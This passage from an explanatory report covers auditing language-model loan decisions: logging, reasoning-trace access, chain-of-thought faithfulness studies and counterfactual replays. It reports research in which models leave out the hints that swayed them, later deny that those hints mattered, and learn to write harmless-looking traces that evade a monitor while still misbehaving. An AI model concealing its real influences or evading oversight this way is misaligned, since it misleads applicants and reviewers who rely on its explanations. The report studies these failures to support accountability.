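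The usual remedy is outside anchoring, in which the bank regularly sends its latest hash to a system it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service or a public log that only accepts additions. If the bank sent 4af2 on the evening of the decision and later rebuilt the chain, the new third hash would differ from the one held outside the bank. A bank that anchors once a day still has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries. A digital signature on each entry is a weaker safeguard against the bank itself, because a bank that holds its own signing key can re-sign altered entries.

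### Two designs for the log

Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to cover a model from its selection through testing and release to later incidents. Small programs called emitters send events to the log from the tools that engineers already use. Every event has the same core fields, including the time, the person or system responsible, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and the two hashes. Managers use a command-line tool to add their own entries when they approve a release, waive a requirement or attest that a condition has been met. Each of these entries records who made the decision and why.

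This would help the bank find information that isn't in a single loan file, such as who approved the loan assistant, whether anyone tested it on outdated manuals, and when someone last changed the prompt template or the search settings. Ojewale and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a bank's mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product. They conclude that the bank could establish the versions, settings and approvals from the log, but would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why the customer received bad advice.

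One reason is that their software doesn't keep the conversation. For each model call, it records hashes of the request and response, the time taken and, optionally, a short preview. To protect privacy, they recommend favouring metadata over raw text, and the log can point to fuller records with stricter access controls. With only a hash, the loan reviewer could still try rebuilding the prompt twice, once with each edition of the manual, to see which version gives the stored hash. But this works only if every other character is right, and one extra space would make both attempts fail.

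Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but publish no measurements of it. The timings from *AuditWeave* suggest they are right about the hashing. The staff time spent writing approvals and investigating the results may be a larger overhead, and nobody has measured that either. The paper leaves to future research how auditors would use such logs and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour.

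*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) focuses on the reasons for a decision. Its schema has fields for a claim, its premises, the general rule that links them (the "warrant"), the evidence, possible objections, failed checks and missing information. In the loan case, the claim might be that the applicant exceeds the lending limit. The premise would be the ratio of 44%, and the warrant would be the bank's rule of denying loans above 43%. A reviewer could see which rule the decision supposedly relied on, without reading 20,000 tokens.

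The schema has a strict rule of "no durable state change without a record". A bank that adopted it would not let its software send a denial until a valid record existed. If decisive evidence was unavailable, the software would have to hold the decision. Nobody could overwrite a record, so a correction after a complaint would appear as a new revision beside the original. Chang and Chang also separate the verdict on a claim from the action taken on it, and require whoever acts to add that action to the record. The bank would therefore record the model's recommendation and the officer's decision as two entries, even when they agree.

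The weak point is that a language model may fill in the fields, which makes the warrant in the record one more model-generated explanation. The model could cite the overdraft rule when the 43% limit had caused the denial. Chang and Chang anticipate a version of this objection, that a model would be auditing itself. They reply that under the schema an unreliable model proposes statements that other checks can test, and that users must measure how reliable each step is. Chang and Chang haven't yet measured this themselves. Their main example, a flood rescue in which the system delays a plan until a drone has gathered more evidence, is an illustration, and they leave the experiments for later.

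A bank could sensibly combine parts of both designs. The approvals and configuration changes in Ojewale and colleagues' design give the background to each decision, and the rule against acting without a record is worth copying whatever the record contains. With either design, the bank would still need to keep the full prompt, because a reviewer can catch a field that names the wrong rule much more easily by comparing it with the text the model received.

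### What OpenTelemetry captures by default

A bank's engineers will probably start with monitoring software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions rather than build all of this themselves. Under these conventions, the software leaves out prompts and outputs unless the operator opts in. The operator can choose to record them in the monitoring data, which the conventions describe as suitable mainly where volumes are manageable and privacy rules allow it. For live systems with sensitive data or high volumes, the conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere and recording only a reference to it.

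Greptime (2026), a software vendor, shows that engineers can connect OpenAI's Python library to this kind of monitoring with one line of code but must enable prompt capture separately. A team could easily take only the first step, see data arriving and assume that it was recording everything.

Some products store more. Grafana describes a monitoring service that keeps the system prompts, messages, tool calls and tool results that a customer's software sends to it. The bank can't tell what its own product records from the word "OpenTelemetry" in a brochure, so it has to check the product and its settings.

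The table compares the field list with the conventions as they appeared on the project's main website. "Opt-in" means the software records the item only if the operator switches it on.

| Field | Provision in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Prompt as sent | Opt-in; software may shorten it |
| Template version | A prompt name, but no version |
| Search query | Opt-in |
| Index version | An identifier for the data source, but no version |
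| Passages returned | Opt-in; an identifier and score are enough |
| Passages cut for length | None |
| Model and settings | Model names and common settings, required or recommended where available |
| Tool inputs and results | Opt-in |
| Filter actions | No dedicated field |
| Raw output | Opt-in; software may shorten it |
| What the officer saw and did | No dedicated field |

Even a bank that switches on every option would therefore have gaps to fill. It should also turn off any shortening of messages, since a length limit could remove the page with the 43% figure. Some monitoring systems use sampling, which means they keep data on only some calls to save money. That is fine for measuring average speed, but an applicant may ask about a call that the system dropped. Under the conventions, operators can attach their own code to each call to save the content elsewhere, and that code should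 run whether or not the monitoring system keeps the call. This is probably the best way for the bank to save its snapshots. The conventions don't yet specify a common way to record where the saved content is, so the bank has to choose its own.

OpenTelemetry's conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate project in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they were still under development, with no official release, as of 21 August. If a field is renamed, a search across several years of records may miss the older ones, so the bank should store the version of the conventions with each record.

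### Testing whether the record is complete

The bank can test whether it has stored enough by picking a past decision at random and giving its record to an employee who didn't work on it. The employee must produce the exact text that the model received, using only the record and the stored passages it refers to, not the live index, the current manual or the engineers' memories. The record passes if the hash of that text matches the hash that the bank's software logged when it sent the request. If the software called the model several times, the employee must do this for every call. This answers the question that Guan and colleagues ask of each step: "what exactly did this step see?"

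The bank should run the test on decisions that are several months old. A record that links to the lending policy instead of including its text would pass on the day of the decision, because the link still opens the edition that the model received, but it would fail once someone replaced the policy.

A saved request can also be incomplete. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers, and the bank's software sends only the newest message with a conversation number. The saved request then lacks the earlier messages that the model received. The bank can avoid this by sending the full text each time. It has less control over other things on the provider's side, such as data left in a server's memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites evidence that such data can change what an agent decides after its software has returned to an earlier point, and recommends marking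 the record when the operator can't inspect that memory.

In the loan case, a colleague with only the ordinary application log couldn't start rebuilding the prompt. A colleague with a pointer to the manual would insert the current version, with its 45% limit, and get a prompt with the wrong hash. With the stored passages, the colleague could rebuild all 20,000 tokens, including the page from the old manual.

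## What a model's own reasoning can and cannot explain

If the bank's record contains a reasoning trace, a reviewer will probably read it first, because it is much shorter than the prompt and seems to answer the applicant's question. Suppose the trace in the loan case includes the sentences "The ratio is 44%, above the 43% limit. The statement also shows three overdrafts. Denial is appropriate." That would lead the reviewer straight to the old manual. Before writing to the applicant, the reviewer needs to know whether this text is what the model generated or a summary of it, and whether the limit affected the recommendation.

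### What providers let a customer store

With the big commercial models, the bank usually can't store the trace itself. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text they see is "never the raw chain of thought" but a summary of it, and a setting controls whether they receive that summary. For Claude Mythos Preview, the default setting omits it, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, so a bank that never changed the setting would have no readable reasoning in its records. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide written for the older o3 and o4-mini models, also explains that customers see only a summary of the reasoning.

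A summary of the trace may leave out the detail that matters. In the loan case, a short summary of the 5,000 tokens of reasoning might read "The applicant's debts and recent overdrafts fall outside the lending criteria". That could be a fair summary, but it omits the 43%. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, which describes the Claude 4 models, customers pay for all the thinking tokens, not just those in the summary. The bank should therefore store the billed token count with the summary, so that a reviewer can see how much text is missing. Anthropic also warns there that its way of summarising may change, so summaries from different months could differ even if the traces were alike.

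Both companies can also return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer's software sends back in later calls so that the model can continue from it. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that he found a 600-character encrypted signature and no text in his own saved logs. He adds that Anthropic holds the key and that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full thinking output. A bank can keep the encrypted copy but would need the provider's help to use it in a dispute.

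The record should keep these kinds of text separate. *Class ResponseReasoningItem*, the documentation for part of OpenAI's Java library, lists separate fields for the summary, the reasoning text and the encrypted content. If the bank's database merges them into one field called "reasoning", a reviewer may mistake a summary for the trace. The record should also note why a field is empty. OpenAI lets customers set how much reasoning a model does, including "none" on some models, so an empty field could mean that the model did no separate reasoning or that the provider withheld it.

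A bank can get the full trace by using an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own computers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software should return the raw trace of the company's open-weight models, and says its hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". The bank's choice of model therefore affects what evidence it will have later. How much this should influence the choice depends on what a full trace can prove.

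### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's output. They say a trace must identify the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but need not describe every calculation inside the model. They break this requirement down into four conditions.

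Causal relevance means that the stated steps affect the conclusion. If the model would still recommend denial after someone changed "above the 43% limit" to "below the 43% limit" in the trace, that step was irrelevant. Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from another factor that the reasoning hides. A complete trace includes every factor critical to the result, so it must mention the overdrafts if they contributed to the denial. Soundness means that the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or the law.

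Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness isn't a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. The second view makes more sense for a disputed decision. If the model applied an outdated rule, a reviewer needs a trace that accurately shows this, even though the reasoning is bad.

Some failures are visible to anyone who reads the trace. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The final answer is right, but the written steps don't lead to it. A loan reviewer could similarly notice that a trace gives the debt ratio as 46% in one paragraph and 44% in the next. A factor that influenced the decision but is missing from the trace is much harder to notice, because the remaining text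 can still be coherent. To measure how often models omit such factors, researchers add one to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it.

### The hint test

The hint test uses multiple-choice questions. The researcher first asks the model a question without a hint, and the model answers B. The researcher then asks again with an added cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced the answer and checks whether the trace acknowledges the professor. The result is a simple proportion:

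Faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 20 questions out of 100 and acknowledges the hint in 8 of those 20 reasoning traces, its acknowledgement rate is 40%. The other 80 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected the answer.

The best-known early figures come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Much newer models have replaced both. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 academic questions, always with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for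 ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues had reported for it. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint, and that the provider may have updated the model. His higher figures therefore don't show that traces became far more faithful within a year.

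The result also depends on who marks the traces. Young got the 69.7% by using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge. His other method, which searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6%. For hints about a professor's opinion, the judge gave 53.9% and the other method 97.3%, probably because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent work. Similarly, a bank that searches its traces for "43%" would find every trace that contains the figure, including those in which the model went on to base its recommendation on something else.

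These tests can also count a faithful trace as unfaithful. Young compared one run without the hint to one run with it, using settings that reduce random variation but may not remove it. If an answer changed by chance, the hint had no influence and the trace correctly omitted it. Even a high rate of acknowledgment doesn't show that traces are complete because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a trace that acknowledges the hint may still leave out other factors.

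A lending limit differs from the planted hints because the bank instructs the model to apply it, so the model would probably write it down more often than it acknowledges a professor's opinion. Information the model should not use, such as the applicant's surname, is more like the planted hints.

### What the trace contains and the answer omits

A bank that can't get the trace may hope to rely on the model's answer instead. Young (2026) tested this on the same 12 models in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* by searching the trace and the answer separately for hint-related keywords. The table covers the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer.

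| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, only the trace contained any sign of the hint. That share was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times. None of those answers mentioned the hint, but 93% of the traces did.

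These numbers are rough because the keywords include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by accident in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. The gap is probably too big for accidental matches to explain all of it, particularly for GPT-OSS-120B. Young hypothesizes that training causes the gap, because developers often reward models for the final answer alone. That seems more plausible than deliberate concealment. The bank should do the same thing in either case, because if it writes its letters from the 500-token answer, it is using the less informative text.

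### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The hint test mainly checks whether a trace omits a factor that influenced the answer. A trace can list every such factor and still poorly reflect how the model reached its answer, because the model may have computed the answer before it wrote most of the steps.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point at which DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settle on an answer. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the numbers inside the model while it was still reasoning. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Then they used another language model to check whether the text of the same partial reasoning had indicated an answer yet. On questions that mainly needed recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer long before the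 second model could find one in the text. On graduate-level science questions, this gap was much smaller.

Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved as the trace went on. A value near zero means the two improved together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been for show. When they stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, with similar accuracy.

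Comparing 44% with 43% is easy, so a model might settle on denial within the first few hundred of its 5,000 tokens. The stated reason could still be true, since the model could have settled on denial because of the 43% limit and then written out the comparison. But the reviewer can't assume that a long and careful trace reflects a long and careful decision. Passages in which the model changes direction deserve more attention, since Boppana and colleagues found them almost only in responses where the probe also recorded a large shift.

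A reviewer may still hope to pick out the decisive sentence by reading closely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how far that is possible. They cut a trace just before a given step, let the model finish it 50 times, and recorded how often it arrived at its original answer. They did the same with the cut just after the step. With V for the proportion before the step and Q for the proportion after it, the importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is:

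A = Q − V

Suppose 30 of 50 continuations end in denial when the cut comes just before the sentence about the 43% limit, and 48 of 50 when it comes just after. Then V is 0.60, Q is 0.96 and the advantage is 0.36, so the sentence made denial much more likely. If both proportions were 0.96, the sentence would not have made denial any more likely, even if it sounded decisive.

In one geometry problem, the model generated two sentences asking whether it had made a mistake. A reader could hardly tell them apart, but the first left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Steps that made a clear difference were rare, at about 2% of the total for the smallest model without its thinking mode.

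Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the important steps from the text alone. The best one scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. After training, scores reached about half of the achievable level for traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20% for traces that ended in a correct one. The study used small models solving mathematics problems and didn't test human readers, so a credit analyst reading a loan trace might do better. But the analyst couldn't check a guess without running the continuations, and the bank can only do that with a model that exposes its full trace and can resume from the middle of it.

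If a model would always calculate the debt ratio correctly at a certain point, that step has an advantage of zero, even though the answer might be wrong without it. The advantage can also be zero because the prompt has already settled the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. At least one step made a difference in 58% of its responses, but in only 15% when they added a cue suggesting the answer. A firm lending rule in the prompt might have a similar effect, leaving the steps in the trace with little influence on the decision.

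### The case for reading traces anyway

Researchers often rely on traces despite these results. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, and found that 217 of them (21.7%) made central claims that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The share was 14 of 35 in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance. Because these groups are small, the true share in medicine could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 56%, and classifying one paper differently would move the share in law and finance by almost eight percentage points. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, though Barez and colleagues added manual checks for the high-stakes fields. The count measures how common the assumption of faithful traces was, not how many of the 217 papers reached wrong results.

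Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous. Both points can be right because they concern different uses. A developer who reads thousands of traces to find common faults can tolerate some omissions, but an applicant has only one trace, and nobody can tell from reading it whether it is incomplete.

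Traces also seem to be more reliable when the model needs them. Du and colleagues cite two works from 2025 for this, by Emmons and colleagues and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This fits the difference Boppana and colleagues found between easy and hard questions. If the applicant had five irregular sources of income and the model added them up over two pages, the sum in the trace would probably be the one it used. But comparing the ratio with the limit is so simple that the model might not need to write it down.

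Explanations can also be useful for prediction. Boppana and colleagues mention work by Mayne and colleagues (2026) among the studies that found this. If many traces refer to a 43% limit, the bank can predict that the model will recommend denial for other applicants with ratios between 43% and 45%, then check their files. It might find the faulty manual this way without proving what caused any particular denial.

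Another objection is that people rationalise too. A loan officer's account of a decision may be no more faithful than the model's, and the law doesn't require evidence of what happened in the officer's brain. Barez and colleagues answer that in important matters other people can check a human account against documents, whereas users often accept a model's reasoning trace unchecked. If the prompt is stored, a reviewer can check the trace against it.

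A bank that trains its own model could accidentally make the model's reasoning traces less reliable. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model for traces that a monitoring program approved of. The model learned to write harmless-looking traces while still misbehaving. If the bank rewarded traces for sounding compliant, the model could likewise learn to write compliant-sounding traces without changing its lending decisions.

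### Asking the model afterwards

A later explanation has a weaker connection to the decision than a trace does. The model generated the trace before its answer, so the trace could have influenced the answer, but an explanation written afterwards could not. The model also keeps no record of its internal calculations from the original run. When the loan officer asks for an explanation, the software can show the model the old prompt and answer, but the model then has to infer the reasons from them, much as any other reader of the file would.

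A model may no longer have access to its reasoning trace even if the officer asks a follow-up question ten seconds after the recommendation. In the conversations that OpenAI describes, the system discards the reasoning tokens after each turn and carries only the inputs and outputs forward.

A model's description of its method can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. Part of the model roughly estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other parts did the addition more exactly. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That method also gives the right sum, so nobody could have discovered that the description was wrong by checking the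 arithmetic.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions with misleading hints and compared what they wrote unprompted with what they replied when asked about the hints. In the 1,908 trials of the ordinary condition, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. Unlike Young's faithfulness rate, this figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no reason to mention it. When Mehta then asked whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning, the model replied in 99.4% of the trials that it had noticed them.

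Mehta takes this as evidence that the models had seen the hints all along and left them out, but he warns that his follow-up question may itself have produced the high figure. A simpler reason for doubt is that he asked it in the same conversation, with the original question still in view, so a model could find the hint by rereading. Its reply therefore doesn't show that it had noticed the hint when it first answered.

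Mehta's results are less reassuring for the trials that matter most, the 382 across all conditions of the main experiment in which a model followed the hint without mentioning it. He records a denial at the follow-up question in 317 of them, or 83%. That fits with the 99.4% only if, in most of these replies, the model admitted seeing the hint but denied that it had influenced the answer. If so, the later explanation was wrong about what influenced the answer, which is what an applicant would want to know.

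To avoid the problem, the bank might tell the model in advance to report everything that influences it. Mehta tested a similar instruction, which told models to check for hints and state whether they would follow them. In the main experiment, every response then mentioned a hint. But when the questions contained no hints, models given the same instruction still reported one in 68.2% of 220 trials. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the instruction, and the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The groups' questions may not have been equally difficult, so part of that change may have other causes. A bank should still test such an instruction before using it, because it could add invented influences to the record and make the recommendations worse.

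A model can still help a reviewer after the decision if the question is about the stored text. For example, the reviewer can ask which passages in a 20,000-token prompt state a debt-to-income limit, then check the reply by looking up those passages. But if the reviewer asks whether the limit affected the recommendation, the model has no record of that computation to consult. The bank should save any later explanation as a separate entry with its own date, prompt and model version, so that nobody mistakes it for reasoning from the day of the decision.

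### What a reviewer may infer

The table applies these findings to five things a reviewer might find in the loan file.

| Stored text | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace gives the income as $2,400; the application form says $4,200 | The reasoning contains a misread fact | Whether the correct income would have led to approval |
| Trace applies a 43% limit, and the prompt contains the old manual | An outdated rule entered the reasoning, and other applicants may be affected | Whether the limit, the overdrafts or both led to the denial |
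| Trace discusses only the overdrafts | The model generated reasoning about the overdrafts before it answered | Whether the limit also had an effect |
| Provider's summary discusses only the overdrafts | The provider's account of the trace includes the overdrafts | Whether the full trace mentions the limit |
| Later explanation blames the overdrafts | The overdrafts are a possible cause to test | What happened in the original run |

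Traces are most useful for finding errors like those in the first two rows. A misread income or an outdated limit appears in the trace, and the reviewer can confirm the error by checking the trace against the prompt and the current manual. This works even if the trace is incomplete, because the reviewer is checking a statement in it.

Silence is much weaker evidence. Mehta concludes that a missing mention gives almost no evidence that a factor had no influence, which goes a little too far. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the old limit did or did not affect the recommendation. Suppose also that the trace would mention the limit 70% of the time if it had an effect, which is close to the average in Young's hint tests, and 20% of the time if it had none. The second figure is invented. If the trace doesn't mention the limit, the chance that it had an effect falls from 50% to 27%:

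(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.27

With a model that mentions only 40% of its influences, like the lowest scorer in Young's study, the chance that the limit mattered falls only to 43%. The model's failure to mention the limit is therefore some evidence that it didn't matter, but even in the better case the chance that it did is more than one in four. A bank should not tell an applicant on that basis that the old manual played no part.

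The bank can act before it knows what caused the denial. Once it finds the 43% limit in the trace or the prompt, it can remove the old manual from the collection, reassess the applicant under the current one and look for other applicants with the same problem. It can also truthfully write that the reasoning generated with the recommendation applied an outdated limit. To write that the outdated limit caused the denial, it has to run the model again with the current manual in the prompt and see whether the recommendation changes.

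## Re-running a decision to test what caused it

To find out whether the old manual caused the denial, the bank can give the model the same file with the current manual instead. Because the output varies by chance, the bank has to run both versions many times and compare how often each leads to a denial. Running the same model again on the stored inputs is called a replay, and changing one of those inputs makes it a counterfactual test.

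### How to run the test

The tester starts by restoring the exact request from the decision record, including the model version, the settings and the full prompt. If the model originally looked up the applicant's credit file, the software should return the stored copy instead of the live file. When the tester changes part of the request and runs it again, the model may look up something it didn't look up the first time, so the record will have no copy to return. The tester should count those runs separately.

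The tester then replays the unchanged prompt many times, with a new random seed each time, and counts the denials. Suppose 82% of these runs end in denial. A tester who skipped this step, swapped in the current manual, ran the model once and got an approval might blame the old manual for the denial, although 18% of runs would have ended in approval without the change. The tester can also use these replays to check the record. If the model almost never recommends denial on the prompt restored from the record, either the original denial was a rare event or the record is missing something.

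Next, the tester changes one factor. In the loan case, the tester replaces the passages from the old manual with the matching passages from the current one, in the same position. Deleting them would instead test how the model behaves when it has no limit to apply. The two editions may also differ in other ways, such as how they treat overdrafts. To isolate the limit, the tester can run another version that keeps the old text and changes only "43%" to "45%".

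The tester should alternate between the versions so that an unannounced change at the provider affects both equally. It also helps to decide beforehand how many runs to do and how to count an answer such as "refer to a senior officer". Otherwise the tester could keep adding runs, or reclassify unclear answers, until the result looks convincing.

### The loan case in numbers

Suppose the bank runs each version 200 times. With the old manual the model recommends denial in 164 runs (82%), and with the current manual in 96 runs (48%). With p₁ and p₀ for these two proportions and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of runs, the difference and its 95% interval are:

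d = p₁ − p₀ = 0.82 − 0.48 = 0.34

d ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ) = 0.34 ± 0.09

The old manual therefore raised the denial rate by about 34 percentage points, with an interval from about 25 to 43. With 50 runs of each version and the same proportions, the interval would be about 17 to 51, which would still show an effect but leave its size much less certain.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the provider's software stores the first answer and returns it for identical requests, 200 replays provide no more information than one. A tester who checks many factors should also expect false alarms. Out of 20 factors that have no effect, about one will produce a 95% interval that excludes zero.

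The bank may want to estimate the effect across everyone the model assessed under the old manual. Repeated runs for one applicant use the same file, so they are not independent evidence about the others. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a similar problem in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, because several of their claims came from the same question. They recalculated their result 2,000 times, each time drawing questions at random with all their claims. The bank could do the same with applicants, keeping each applicant's runs together.

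### What the difference leaves open about the original run

The 34 points measure how much the old manual raises the model's chance of denying this application. The original run happened only once, and the model might have denied the application with the current manual too.

The bank can use the number of denials under each manual to calculate the smallest and largest share of the old manual's denials in which that manual made the difference. Suppose each of the 200 runs with the old manual has a twin that uses the current manual and is otherwise the same, including its chance events. The old manual produces 164 denials and the twins produce 96. Even if all 96 are twins of runs that ended in denial, the other 68 denials turn into approvals. So the old manual made the difference in at least 68 of the 164 denials, or 41%. Only 104 twins end in approval, so it made the difference in at most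 104 of the 164, or 63%.

The chance that this applicant's denial depended on the old manual is therefore between 41% and 63%, before allowing for sampling error. More runs would reduce the sampling error but still leave a range, because nobody can observe the same run under both manuals. A bank that controlled the whole system could try to recreate the run under the current manual by reusing the original random numbers. But once the two texts differ by one token, the same random number selects from a different set of candidate tokens, so the result depends on how the software uses those numbers.

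The bank also has to consider the overdrafts. Testing them separately from the manual could mislead it, so it is safer to run all four combinations of the two. The second column below continues the invented example.

| | Statement with three overdrafts | Statement without overdrafts |
|---|---|---|
| Old manual | 164 of 200 denied (82%) | 130 of 200 denied (65%) |
| Current manual | 96 of 200 denied (48%) | 10 of 200 denied (5%) |

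Removing the overdrafts lowers the denial rate by 43 points under the current manual, but by only 17 points in the original prompt, where the old limit often led to denial anyway. A tester who used only the original prompt might call the overdrafts a minor factor. When removing them, the tester also has to adjust the fees and running balances on the statement, or the model may react to a statement that doesn't add up.

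The table also shows that even with the right policy and the applicant's true record, the model recommends denial 48% of the time, so the outcome of a single run is close to a coin toss. A bank that corrected the manual, ran the model once more and sent the applicant the result would not have given them a sound decision.

### Why replays differ even at temperature zero

The bank could set the temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the most likely token every time. In theory, the same prompt should then produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. There were 80 different answers among the 1,000. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 placed Feynman's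 birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model performs an enormous number of such additions.

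A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how its software divides up the additions and therefore their order. So the same loan file can get slightly different numbers at a busy moment than at night. This usually makes no visible difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice.

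Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the random choice of tokens, and that removing differences in the arithmetic requires changes to the serving software. Thinking Machines Lab changed the software to keep the order of additions the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

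vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, have since added deterministic modes, but these don't work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether the models' raw scores for the next token stayed identical to the last bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations they tested matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches under every kind of variation. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the software processed the prompt in pieces of a different size. A mismatch doesn't necessarily change the wording of the answer, but the bank can't assume that a mode called "deterministic" will reproduce the scores exactly.

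Qin and colleagues built a system that gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. This loss of speed may be the main reason few services offer exact replay. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when a single request in a batch needed deterministic processing, the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) is designed to avoid this loss by scheduling and padding batches so that the faster standard routines can still give repeatable results.

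Exact replay would mainly help the bank show that its record is complete. If the restored request reproduces the original answer word for word, the record is very unlikely to be missing anything important. The bank would still need the 400 runs, because a deterministic system at temperature zero gives only one answer for each prompt. Another answer may have been almost as probable, and a harmless change in wording could then reverse the result. To measure how often the model gives each answer, the tester still needs to keep the original temperature and vary the seed.

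### When the provider retires the model

Re-running a decision to test its cause requires the original model. Once the provider withdraws it, the bank can still read the stored prompt and show that it contained an outdated limit, but can no longer measure how the limit affected the recommendation. Running the same prompt on the successor shows only how the successor responds. If the successor recommends denial more often with the old manual, it is more plausible that the original did too, but the size of the effect could be very different.

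Notice periods depend on the provider, the product and the contract, and providers can revise them, so the bank should check the period for each model it uses. Suppose the provider gives 60 days' notice and retires the model six months after the loan decision. An applicant who complains in the eighth month is too late for a replay, even though the bank has kept a complete record. To reduce this risk, the bank should use the notice period to run the tests for every open complaint and for a sample of other denials, particularly those close to the limit. It could also negotiate a contract that requires the provider to keep the old model available for disputes.

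A bank that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy indefinitely, but an exact replay requires more than the weights. Under the definition Qin and colleagues use, the number format and every part of the hardware and software that affects the results must also stay the same, so the bank should archive the software with the weights. Comparing denial rates probably doesn't require such an exact match, because small rounding differences would add a little noise to the results for both versions of the prompt. A bank that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company also needs to know whether the company runs a compressed version, since the public weights might behave differently.

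### Finding the passages that mattered

The reviewer may not know which part of the prompt to change in a counterfactual test. The prompt in the loan case is about 15,000 words long, and testing each passage separately, with hundreds of runs each, would be slow. Context attribution methods rank the parts of a prompt by their influence on the answer.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the problem under that name. Their method removes a random half or so of the passages, measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from what remains, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a simple equation to the results. With p for the probability of the original answer, and vᵢ equal to 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it is absent, the equation is:

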